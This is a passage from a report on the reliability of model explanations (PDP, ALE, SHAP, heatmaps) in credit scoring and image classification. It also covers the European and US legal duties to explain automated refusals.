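Splitting a sample leaves fewer cases for each curve. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, show that the sampling variance of a partial dependence curve is proportional to 1/n. Once the curve is centred, this variance comes entirely from interactions, which is why the credit model's curve for wages kept its slope when the customers changed.

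In the example with groups A and B, each person's slope is +1 or −1. If an auditor draws 100 people at random from an evenly split population, the average slope will typically differ from zero by about 0.1. That is much smaller than the 0.6 she would get from an 80/20 population. A larger sample would reduce the 0.1 error but not the 0.6 error. ALE needs more data because each interval uses only the cases inside it. With 100 cases and 20 intervals, each average is calculated from five people.

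Heiß and colleagues also ran simulations to test whether analysts should draw the curves from training data or from data the model has not seen. Unseen data are cleaner in theory, but the difference in bias was negligible and mattered less than the training set's usually larger size.

The same model can produce different explanation curves with two datasets that look alike. Woźnica and colleagues trained a classifier to predict heart disease and explained it with two datasets of the same size. Each feature had nearly the same distribution in both, and the predictions differed by only 0.07 on average. The partial dependence and ALE curves for one feature rose steadily with one dataset but showed no visible rising trend with the other. The researchers had deliberately altered one of the datasets, so the example shows that this can happen but doesn't show how often.

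Matching distributions show how common each value is but not which values occur together, so they offer limited reassurance. For example, two customer files can contain the same wages and savings but pair them differently. When features interact, the curve for a third feature depends on those pairings.

Woźnica and colleagues advise auditors to check curves on several datasets, such as the training and test data. Given the simulations by Heiß and colleagues, curves from training and test data with the same source should usually agree, so this comparison would mainly detect small samples or an overfitted model. An auditor would probably learn more by comparing different populations, for example all applicants, recent refusals and current customers.

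### Would access to the model's internals help?

The problems with average curves are part of a broader case against audits that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, question whether such methods can support valid fairness audits when the stakes are high and interests conflict. They focus on partial dependence and ICE plots but expect the same problems with other methods of this kind. The plots depend on data that may be unrepresentative and that leave out people who dropped out before collection. They cover only the features the model takes as inputs, so they can miss discrimination through a proxy. Averaging can also hide interactions.

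Their hiring simulation combines several of these problems. It starts with 2,000 job seekers, and 63% of one gender group apply, compared with 23% of the other. Experience rises with age at a different rate in each group. Age itself raises the chance of an interview for one gender and lowers it for the other, so an average curve for age would mix the two effects according to the share of each gender among applicants. A model that uses only experience has no age or gender input to plot, but its predictions can still reflect the two groups' unequal experience.

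These are real failures, but few of them result from a lack of access to the model's internals. The credit model has only two weights, and anyone who reads them has complete access. An auditor would still need data and knowledge from outside the model to learn whether the bank's customers resemble its applicants, whether savings act as a proxy for ethnicity, or whether some people never applied because they expected a refusal. Interactions are a property of the model, but an auditor can find them without seeing its internals by submitting the same applicant with different ages and genders. Hansen and Loftus's own subgroup curves also require only inputs and outputs.

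Internal access helps most with completeness, because a finite set of queries can miss a rule that applies to very few applicants, while someone who reads the rule in the code will find it. This advantage shrinks for a large neural network, because an auditor can have the weights without understanding them. Hansen and Loftus conclude that auditors must consider causal structure, the sources of the data and the choice of variables. That is a strong argument against relying on the query interface alone, but it does not show that an auditor with good data on applicants and outcomes must also see inside the model.

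### The same applicant, explained twice

An explanation can change from one run to the next even when the model, the applicant and the full set of customers stay the same. One cause is the random sampling of reference rows. In the credit example, a sample of 100 customers will contain about 10 payers, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual. For a customer with wages of 32 and savings of 47, each feature contributes 3.3 points when measured against all customers. If the sample contains 13 payers with typical values, savings contribute more than wages, 2.9 points to 0.8. If it contains 7, wages contribute more than savings, 5.8 points to 3.7.

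*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures how often this happens with real data. The researchers trained five types of model, from decision trees to neural networks, on four datasets. They used 100 reference rows and repeated each explanation with five random seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. They set separate seeds for the model and the explainer so they could compare the effects of retraining and drawing new reference rows. Retraining generally had the larger effect on the two small datasets, and drawing new reference rows had the larger effect on the two large ones.

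The table gives the results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with new explainer seeds and the same trained model. The FT-Transformer had the highest rates of change in the top three.

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different top three | Pairs of runs with different leading feature | Cases where five runs disagreed on the leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
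| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 24% | not reported | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The last dataset contains the same public loan records from which Woźnica and colleagues took their defaulted customer. For two thirds of the borrowers tested, the factor ranked as most important depended on the run.

A common measure of stability misses nearly all of this. It treats each explanation as a list of numbers and calculates the distance between the lists. The researchers counted two explanations as different if this distance exceeded what a model of random variation would produce, about 0.12 for ten features. Almost no pairs exceeded that threshold. But if the top two features have attributions of 0.050 and 0.048 and swap values, the leading feature changes while the distance is less than 0.003. When several features are nearly tied, a small distance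 is therefore weak evidence that their ranking is unchanged.

Attributions for one German Credit applicant varied widely over five runs, although the case was not borderline: the model put the probability of bad credit risk at 0.94. The attribution for the amount of credit ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. No feature made the top three in more than three runs. This applicant was exceptional, as the typical case in that dataset had three features that reached the top three in at least four runs. For this applicant, a list of "main reasons" would give a false impression of precision, and a statement that several features contributed similar amounts would be better supported.

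### Stability at a price

An analyst can make the results more repeatable by replacing the reference rows with cluster centres. On the Give Me Some Credit data, however, the top three features for a decision tree then differed from those obtained with the full reference data in 89% of comparisons, but in only 6% with randomly chosen rows.

A model's prediction for an average customer need not equal its average prediction. Suppose a model gives 0 to anyone with wages below 45 and 1 to everyone else. If half the customers have wages of 20 and half have 80, the average prediction is 0.5, but the prediction for a single cluster centre at 50 is 1. An explanation based on that centre will be perfectly stable because it starts from 1 every time, but its starting point is a customer who does not exist, not the average prediction of 0.5. In the linear credit model, centres weighted by cluster size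 would preserve the averages, so using them would do no harm.

Using more reference rows makes the top-ranked features more consistent between runs. On the same loan data, raising the number from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of run pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all the training rows nearly eliminated the differences. For neural networks on German Credit, 9–13% of pairs still differed under most sampling methods even with all the training rows. That dataset has 16 features, which gives 65,536 combinations of present and absent features. The software tried at most 1,024 of them, so the choice of combinations was a second source of random variation.

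Explaining all 9,000 test cases in the loan data took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days, which is a serious obstacle to frequent monitoring. But each case took only about ten seconds on average, so an auditor could repeat the explanation for one applicant's contested decision five times in about a minute.

### Why did a study of concrete find stable results?

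Other researchers have found SHAP to be stable with reference samples of about this size. He, Li and Gong (2026), in *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration*, predicted the strength of a type of low-carbon concrete and related materials. They calculated SHAP values with 50, 100, 150 and 200 reference rows, and the size and order of the feature importances hardly changed.

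The two studies measured different things. He and colleagues averaged the absolute attributions over a test set of about 600 records, and then over ten train-test splits. An unusual reference sample shifts attributions for many records in the same direction, making positive ones smaller and negative ones larger in absolute size. If positive and negative attributions are fairly evenly balanced, much of this change cancels out in the average. An explanation for a single borrower has no such averaging to cancel the shift.

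Averaging may not be the whole explanation. The concrete's age was consistently the most important feature for its strength, and a feature with a clear lead is unlikely to lose first place. The model was also smooth (a Gaussian process regression), whereas the loan results above came from a neural network. To separate these causes, someone would have to explain individual concrete records repeatedly, using the same model with different reference samples. He and colleagues report no such test.

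Repeated runs sometimes agree without any averaging over cases. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP gave almost identical attributions on every run for two datasets. This would be expected if the software used fixed reference data and there were few enough features for it to try every combination, because no step would then be random.

A monitoring team whose model is retrained regularly can see feature rankings change even if its explainer is stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 retrained models. When the training and test data changed each time, 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order, compared with 23% when both stayed fixed and only the random seed for training changed. The paper attributes the difference to the changing test cases, but the training data changed too, so the experiment does not isolate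 the effect of the sample examined. A team can isolate that effect by explaining the same model on two sets of cases.

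## Who is the explanation for, and what can each audience conclude from it?

An explanation of a credit refusal can have at least four kinds of reader: the model's developer, an internal validator, an outside auditor or regulator, and the applicant. The validator works for the bank but did not build the model, and advises whether the bank should use it. These readers ask different questions, which require different reference data and samples, so an explanation that helps one reader can mislead another.

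### One refusal, four questions

| Audience | Question | Suitable sample and reference data | Can conclude | Cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the model learned sensible differences between customers? | Individual cases that look odd, compared with past defaulters or payers | Which inputs set a customer's score apart from that group's | That those inputs affect repayment |
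| Internal validator | Does the model respond sensibly to the people who apply? | A random sample of recent applicants, compared with all of them | That scores rise steadily with wages over the range tested | That scores predict repayment, which only outcomes can show |
| Outside auditor or regulator | Does the model put a protected group at a disadvantage? | Applicants from that group, compared with applicants from another | Which inputs account for a gap in average scores | That the gap is lawful or unlawful |
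| Applicant | Was the refusal right, and what would have changed it? | Her own case, compared with customers who only just qualified | How far she fell short of a particular successful customer | That the bank recorded her data correctly |

When the developer compares the refused applicant with past defaulters, her wages add 25 points to her score relative to theirs. This helps explain why the model rated her above them, but it would only confuse her in a refusal letter.

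When the auditor compares every woman in the sample with a reference group of men, the women's attributions add up, on average, to the gap between the two groups' average scores, so she might find that wages account for most of the gap. She can't tell from the attributions whether the law allows a bank to rely on wages in that case.

A bank that has to give the applicant the main reason for her refusal could truthfully name either wages or savings, depending on which borderline customer it compares her with. Each of her counterfactuals describes a customer exactly at the cut-off. Compared with the customer who has wages of 52 and savings of 50, she loses 20 points on wages and 10 on savings. Compared with a customer who has the same savings as her but wages of 58, she loses all the points on wages. If the customer instead has the same wages as her but savings of 80, she loses them all on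 savings.

*Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (Sheh, 2026), a talk giving the speaker's personal views to US insurance regulators, distinguished explanations that justify from explanations that teach. A justification accounts for one decision or a fixed set of decisions, and a slight change to the case can invalidate it. A teaching explanation holds over a range of cases, so people can use it to predict what the model will do. Sheh classed SHAP values as justifications. Justifications are a poor match for validators and auditors, who need to know how the model treats people outside their sample. They are also not ideal for the applicant if she plans to apply again. She could work out her next score from her attributions and the reference averages with the linear credit model, but not with a model that has many thresholds and interactions.

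### Who used explanations in 2020?

In practice, explanations mostly went to developers. For a 2020 study, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so, from about twenty companies, universities and non-profits, discussed how organisations had used explanations.

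Machine-learning engineers were the most common readers of explanations and mainly used them to find faults in their models. Domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators came next. The study lists eight selected deployments. Engineers read the explanations in five, and loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators read them in three. None of the explanations was for the people affected by the decisions. Feature attribution was the most common technique, usually with Shapley values.

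One organisation helped financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. Risk analysts reviewed Shapley values before a model's launch to check that it used the same features as a human would. Customer support staff could use the values too, but customers did not see them, although the organisation hoped to change that. An insurance organisation wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced the price of their policy. The calculation was too slow, and it mostly picked out unusual drivers who influenced everybody's price.

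There were other obstacles to showing explanations to customers. The explanations often conflicted with expert opinion, it was hard to find counterfactuals that described realistic changes, and some explanations could help outsiders reconstruct private data.

The sample was small and far from random. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, and were probably more interested in explanations than the average company. The study is good evidence that such organisations used explanations for internal purposes before 2020, but it can't show how common this is now.

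According to the interviews, every model in financial firms had to pass an internal audit, with tests drawn from rules such as SR 11-7, the US supervisory guidance on model risk. Bhatt and colleagues list three parts of a proper validation: judging whether the model is conceptually sound, monitoring it, and comparing its predictions with outcomes. None of these tests whether an explanation is accurate. Firms saw explanations as an aid to judging conceptual soundness. They also wanted to check whether small changes to an input caused unexpectedly large changes in the output, a check that requires only queries to the model.

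### Can experts recognise a good explanation?

Organisations in the study generally treated domain experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. The organisation that worked on credit risk found that LIME's results did not match human intuition, and it preferred Shapley values. Such a mismatch is worth investigating, but it does not show whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Sheh similarly told the insurance regulators that an explanation that makes no sense in reality may be a good explanation of a bad model.

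Suppose a credit model relies heavily on the postcode. An accurate explanation will surprise the bank's risk analysts, while one that mentions only wages and savings will reassure them. If the bank chooses its explanation method by how well the results match the analysts' expectations, it will tend to choose one that hides the problem. It would do better to check the explanation against the model first, for instance by changing the postcode and running the model again. The analysts can then use their expertise to judge the model's behaviour.

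Sheh suggested that reviewers try to describe what a bad plot of SHAP values would look like. If a validator can't describe an explanation that would lead her to reject the model, she has learned little from one that leads her to approve it.

The formal measures used to evaluate explanations gave readers no better protection. All three deployments for domain experts used completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the right total. Marginal and conditional attributions both meet that requirement, so a loan officer could not tell from the test that the choice between them mattered.

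The presentation can remove even more information. The credit-risk organisation converted attributions into percentages, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", and added the direction of the effect. For the refused applicant, wages make up 78% of the total whether she is compared with all customers or with payers, but they count in her favour in one comparison and against her in the other. A customer support employee who has the percentage and the direction but not the reference group can't know which of the two statements answers the applicant's question.

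None of the listed measures showed whether readers made better decisions. To test this, a bank could give loan officers the same past applications with an accurate explanation, a deliberately wrong one or none, and compare their decisions with the known outcomes. If the officers agreed with the model as often with wrong explanations as with accurate ones, their review would offer little protection against a faulty model.

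### What does European law require?

In the European Union, an applicant's right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman, CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract after the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet automatically rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It also disclosed a score indicating that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal it was supposed to explain.

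The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand and challenge the decision. The Court accepted that a company might achieve this by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

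That is a counterfactual explanation. The credit model's formula is probably short enough to qualify as well, but few real models are this simple.

The word "actually" rules out an explanation that misstates what the company did, but the Court did not specify how closely an explanation must match the model. The Austrian court that referred the case had been worried about this. Its appointed expert wanted CK to receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the company's account. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (Arthur Cox, 2025), a company that considers such information a trade secret must disclose it to a court or supervisory authority for assessment.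 A judge may therefore see evidence that is withheld from the applicant.

The EU's AI Act also requires an explanation for affected people and technical documentation for authorities. The Act defines "provider" more narrowly than the rest of this report does, as the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a "deployer", and a bank that uses its own model can be both.

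*Article 86* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets people ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article includes no test of whether the explanation is accurate. It applies only where other EU law does not already grant the right, so it should matter most when a loan officer uses a score but makes the final decision.

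The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation of a model and its development must include, such as the system's general logic, the main design choices, the relevance of different parameters, and measures to help deployers interpret the outputs. Providers must also report how they measured the system's accuracy, but this requirement doesn't cover the accuracy of its explanations. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the documentation is intended for national authorities and the independent bodies that assess compliance. Smaller firms may use a simplified form.

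Two competent analysts could write different documentation for the same system. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran thousands of defensible analyses of one small language model on one task and turned the results into statements for overseers under Annex IV and for affected people under Article 86. Even the simplest statement for affected people differed in about 40% of pairs of analyses, although it had only two possible versions.

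*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems, including the technical documentation, to 2 December 2027. Credit assessment is among the uses affected (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended timetable (reproduced in *Article 113*, Holistic AI). But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower can use Article 86 before then.

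Even after that date, the Act may not cover a bank's existing model, because it generally applies to high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the new rules start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The GDPR right does not depend on this timetable. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case (2026) published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

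### What must US lenders tell a refused applicant?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require US lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further disclosures when a lender relies on a credit report. Under these laws, lenders must explain the individual decision, for example by citing a "high debt-to-income ratio", but need not describe the model.

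The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published guidance on how the duty applies to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) said that lenders could not pick reasons from a sample checklist if those reasons did not accurately or specifically identify why they had refused someone. An earlier circular dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

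The duty to give reasons still applies after the withdrawal because it is in the statute and the regulation. But the withdrawal removed the Bureau's clearest statements that a complicated model is no excuse for inaccurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

A further change affects outside auditors more than applicants. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a CFPB rule in effect since 21 July 2026, changed the provisions on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, reported that the rule removed all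 references to disparate impact, but that courts might not accept the Bureau's interpretation. If courts do accept it, evidence that a postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity will carry less weight under this law unless the auditor can also show that the lender intended to discriminate.

| Requirement | What the explanation covers | Who receives it | Test of the explanation's accuracy | Position in December 2026 |
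|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it | One decision and the procedure behind it | Affected person | Must describe what the company actually did, but no measure | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in one decision, and the decision's main elements | Affected person | None stated | Unclear until December 2027 |
| AI Act, Annex IV | The model and its development | Authorities and assessment bodies | None stated, only measures of system performance | Applies to credit systems from 2 December 2027 |
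| US notice of refusal | One decision | Refused applicant | Reasons must be specific, but no measure | In force, without the CFPB's circulars on complex models |

### Do affected people need explanations or evidence?

The laws in the table leave the applicant largely dependent on the bank's honesty and competence. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that she needs evidence rather than a better explanation. If the bank tells her that her wages were too low, she may understand the decision perfectly, but she still can't check whether the bank recorded her wages correctly, compare herself with similar applicants, or test whether a different wage would have changed the result.

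Stewart supports this with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. In the resolved cases, people who had obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those without evidence succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Among people with evidence, the success rate was 94% both with a detailed explanation and with none. All four people who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

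Stewart calls these findings diagnostic and does not claim that access caused the successes, since a strong case may make both obtaining evidence and winning more likely. Case selection is another problem, because the cases Stewart took from regulators' enforcement records were consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings, which are largely the outcomes the study counts as success. Regulators can usually obtain evidence, so these cases add successes with access almost by definition. A single researcher did all the coding, and the tables give different counts, 11 and 13, for resolved cases without access.

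Legal cases are also poor evidence about the benefits of explanations. They exclude the applicant who reads that her debts were too high, notices an error and gets the bank to correct it, as well as the applicant who reads an accurate explanation and decides that the refusal was fair. The cases do suggest that explanations help little once a dispute has reached a court or regulator.

As a remedy, Stewart proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation". The refused person could request access within 30 days and submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to the model that made the decision. She would see the resulting scores but not the model's internals. Regulators would define changes that should make no difference, such as reformatting a name. If one of these turned a refusal into an approval, or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, she would have grounds for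 appeal. The organisation would then have to justify the difference, but the decision would not change automatically.

In Stewart's invented example, a hiring system scores a 58-year-old woman at 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer might have cited "insufficient relevant experience" in its explanation and never mentioned the year. Here she decides what to vary, which is the important difference from an ordinary counterfactual explanation.

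The refused loan applicant could likewise enter wages of 58 and see an approval. This would confirm the bank's account but would not give her grounds for appeal, because a credit model is supposed to favour higher wages. She would learn more by changing the postcode she enters. If the score changed, she would know that the model used the postcode, but proving that the postcode was a proxy for ethnicity would still take data on many applicants.

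There are several objections to the proposal, some of which Stewart anticipates:

- **Secrecy.** Stewart argues that the limit of 50 queries would stop people from mapping the model. It would not protect a simple one. The applicant could recover both weights of the credit model from her original score and two more queries, and 50 queries would be enough for a linear model with 50 features. Applicants could also pool their results.
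- **Cheating.** A company could make its system behave well during tests and differently in real use, as some car makers did with emissions. Stewart proposes surprise tests by regulators and penalties.
- **Burden.** Most people do not know which inputs to suspect. In US housing, trained testers, not individual home seekers, usually do this work. Stewart therefore suggests standard sets of 10 to 15 queries that would run automatically on request, with a report in plain language.
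- **Cost.** Banks would have to keep old model versions and run a test service. Stewart expects limited demand, because only about 4% of US consumers who use credit dispute their records each year.

The objection about burden is also the best argument for keeping explanations. A model may have hundreds of inputs, and an explanation can show the applicant which few to test. The secrecy objection is serious for banks with simple models, but a regulator or licensed representative could run the tests for the applicant. Stewart's argument for adding a right to test is good, although the legal cases support it only weakly. It rests mainly on the point that an explanation from the opposing party is hard to trust without some way to check it.

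### Who should choose the explanation?

Under the European rules and the US notice requirement, the organisation that made the decision normally chooses how to explain it, so it can comply with a true statement that suits its interests. For example, a bank that wants to deflect attention from its treatment of low earners could compare the refused applicant with the customer who has the same wages and savings of 80, and tell the applicant that she should have saved more.

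Developers can reasonably choose their own comparisons, because they mostly bear the consequences of a poor choice and can easily try another. Validators and auditors should also choose their own, and they need enough access to the model to do so.

The applicant has the most to lose and usually the least expertise, so leaving the choice of comparison entirely to her would not help much. A regulator could instead prescribe a standard comparison for refusal letters and let her request others. For example, the letter could state the smallest change in each input that would have led to approval with the others unchanged. The bank would then not have to weigh wages against savings, and a single query to the model could confirm each figure.

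This standard would not work in every case. Some refusals depend on several inputs together, so no single change would be enough, and applicants cannot change some inputs, such as their age. A regulator would have to specify what lenders should report in those cases, and might need different rules for credit, hiring and insurance.

Somebody should also check that the explanations given to different audiences are compatible with the same version of the model, though they need not look alike. The amended AI Act makes this easier for public bodies that protect fundamental rights by letting them obtain documentation through market surveillance authorities. An equality body could then check a bank's refusal letters against the bank's technical file. CK had no such file, but she could see that her very good credit score was inconsistent with being refused a €10 phone contract.

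## Can explanations reveal a fault the auditor did not suspect?

An auditor who suspects that a credit model relies on the postcode can test this by changing the postcode on a few applications, so she hardly needs an explanation. Explanations would be more useful if they could reveal a fault she did not suspect. Suppose a bank used an old version of its application form during a recession, when many borrowers defaulted, and its model now gives a lower score to anyone who uses that version. Few people outside the bank would think to check for this.

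A method can be good at confirming a fault the auditor already suspects but useless for discovering one that nobody has suspected, and demonstrations often leave it unclear which they show. In a well-known case from 2019, researchers used a heatmap, a feature attribution for images that marks how much each pixel counted. The heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark in a picture of a horse, and the researchers concluded that the classifier was using the watermark to recognise horses.

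### Why the experimenter has to plant the fault

A success like this does not show how many faults heatmaps miss, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. It also does not show whether the heatmap would have highlighted the watermark for a model whose predictions did not depend on it.

To measure both errors, an experimenter needs some models known to have a fault and others known to be free of it. She usually makes the faulty models by adding a spurious signal to the training data. This is an input pattern, such as a watermark, that predicts the label in those data but has no real connection to the task. She then has to check that the model has learned to use the signal, since contaminated data don't guarantee it. Without the fault-free models, a method that highlighted every watermark would get a perfect score, even if it couldn't tell whether a model used them.

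### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran such a test on image models. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. Their models graded knee arthritis, judged children's bone development from hand X-rays, or identified dog breeds. To make faulty versions, they added a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a background blur to the training images of one class. In the hand X-ray task, for example, the training images of children before puberty carried the tag "MGH".

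They then measured how much each model relied on the signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model had not assigned to the contaminated class, added the signal, and calculated the share that switched to that class. A model counted as faulty if the share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. This makes the comparison clean but leaves out the models in between. A model whose prediction changes in 30% of cases when a tag is added could do a lot of harm in a hospital, and its explanations would probably be harder to read than those of a model whose prediction changes almost every time.

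The researchers compared heatmaps with an index of structural similarity, on which identical images score 1. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used the index in three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares a faulty model's heatmap for an image containing the signal with an ideal heatmap, which highlights the signal and nothing else. A high score is good.
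- The cause-for-concern measure compares a faulty model's heatmap with a normal model's for an image without the signal. A high score is bad, because an auditor who had only such images would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the same two models' heatmaps for an image with the signal. A high score is bad, because the normal model then looks faulty. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal heatmap for the faulty one.

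The table gives the bone-age results for four attribution methods, all of which need access to the model's internals.

| Method | Known tag | Cause for concern (tag) | False alarm (tag) | Normal model against ideal heatmap (tag) | Known blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
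| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

When an image contained the tag and the model relied on it, all four methods highlighted the tag, with scores from 0.65 to 0.81. But they also tended to highlight it when the model did not use it. The normal model's heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal heatmap for the faulty model, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence even for an auditor who already suspects the tag. A better test is to paste the tag onto other X-rays and count how many predictions change, which is how the researchers identified the faulty models.

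The blur defeated all four methods even though the researchers knew where to look.

The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, a concept-based method, measures how strongly a class responds to a concept that the user defines by collecting example images. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when those were tested as concepts, but not on the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. Its scores for ordinary clinical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, did not differ detectably between faulty and normal models, so an auditor who tested only anatomy would have missed the fault. Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a given prediction, had a similar limitation because the auditor had to start from a test image that contained the signal.

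### Why do heatmaps raise false alarms?

More recent evidence suggests that heatmaps respond largely to whatever stands out in an image. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was no longer more common on dogs.

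The researchers applied five attribution methods to test photographs with and without the watermark, and measured how much importance each method assigned to the watermarked area relative to the whole image. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which does not use the model.

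Some of the importance that the heatmaps assign to the watermark in the clean models may be genuine. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on plain photographs and 0.87 when half the photographs had one, so the watermark did disturb their predictions a little. But an auditor wants to know whether the model uses the watermark as a sign of a dog, and these heatmaps could not show that. Clark and colleagues used absolute values, which discard the direction of each pixel's effect and may have removed some information that would have helped.

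The same ambiguity arises with sound. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a test on an emotion-recognition model whose training recordings contained planted coughs. The explanations located the coughs well, with an average AUC of 0.92. But in the paper's example, a second model, trained on clean recordings, also gave the cough some importance, probably because its training data contained very few coughs. An auditor who had only the second model could have wrongly reported that it had learned a shortcut.

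### Were the faulty models really impossible to spot?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal a signal that the user does not know about. Their figures for the tag support this less clearly. Three of the four attribution methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42 on the cause-for-concern measure across the three tasks, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. Faulty and normal models therefore produced different heatmaps, even for images without a tag. Only Guided Backpropagation, which scored 0.64 to 0.75, produced fairly similar heatmaps for both.

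This difference is useful only if two normal models produce more similar heatmaps, and none of the three measures compares two normal models. Networks trained from different random starting points can produce different explanations without either having a fault, as the retraining experiments with SHAP showed for tabular data. The difference would be a strong sign of a fault if two normal models scored 0.8, but no sign of one if they also scored about 0.4.

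An auditor typically has only the model under audit, with no normal model to compare it to. The faulty model's heatmap for an X-ray without a tag may look odd next to a normal model's, but on its own it looks like any other heatmap of a hand. The auditor could ask the provider for an earlier version, but if that version learned from the same X-rays, it would probably have the same fault. She could also train a model on another hospital's images. Any difference between the two models' heatmaps would be a reason to investigate further, but not proof of a fault, because it could come from the other hospital's different patients or scanners.

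### What people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
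|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When reviewers had no warning of a fault, every kind of explanation lowered their rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The rating fell to 2 only when reviewers were warned and saw concept scores. The researchers took this to mean that every method had failed at discovery. In practice they were right, because a hospital would not withdraw a model over a neutral rating.

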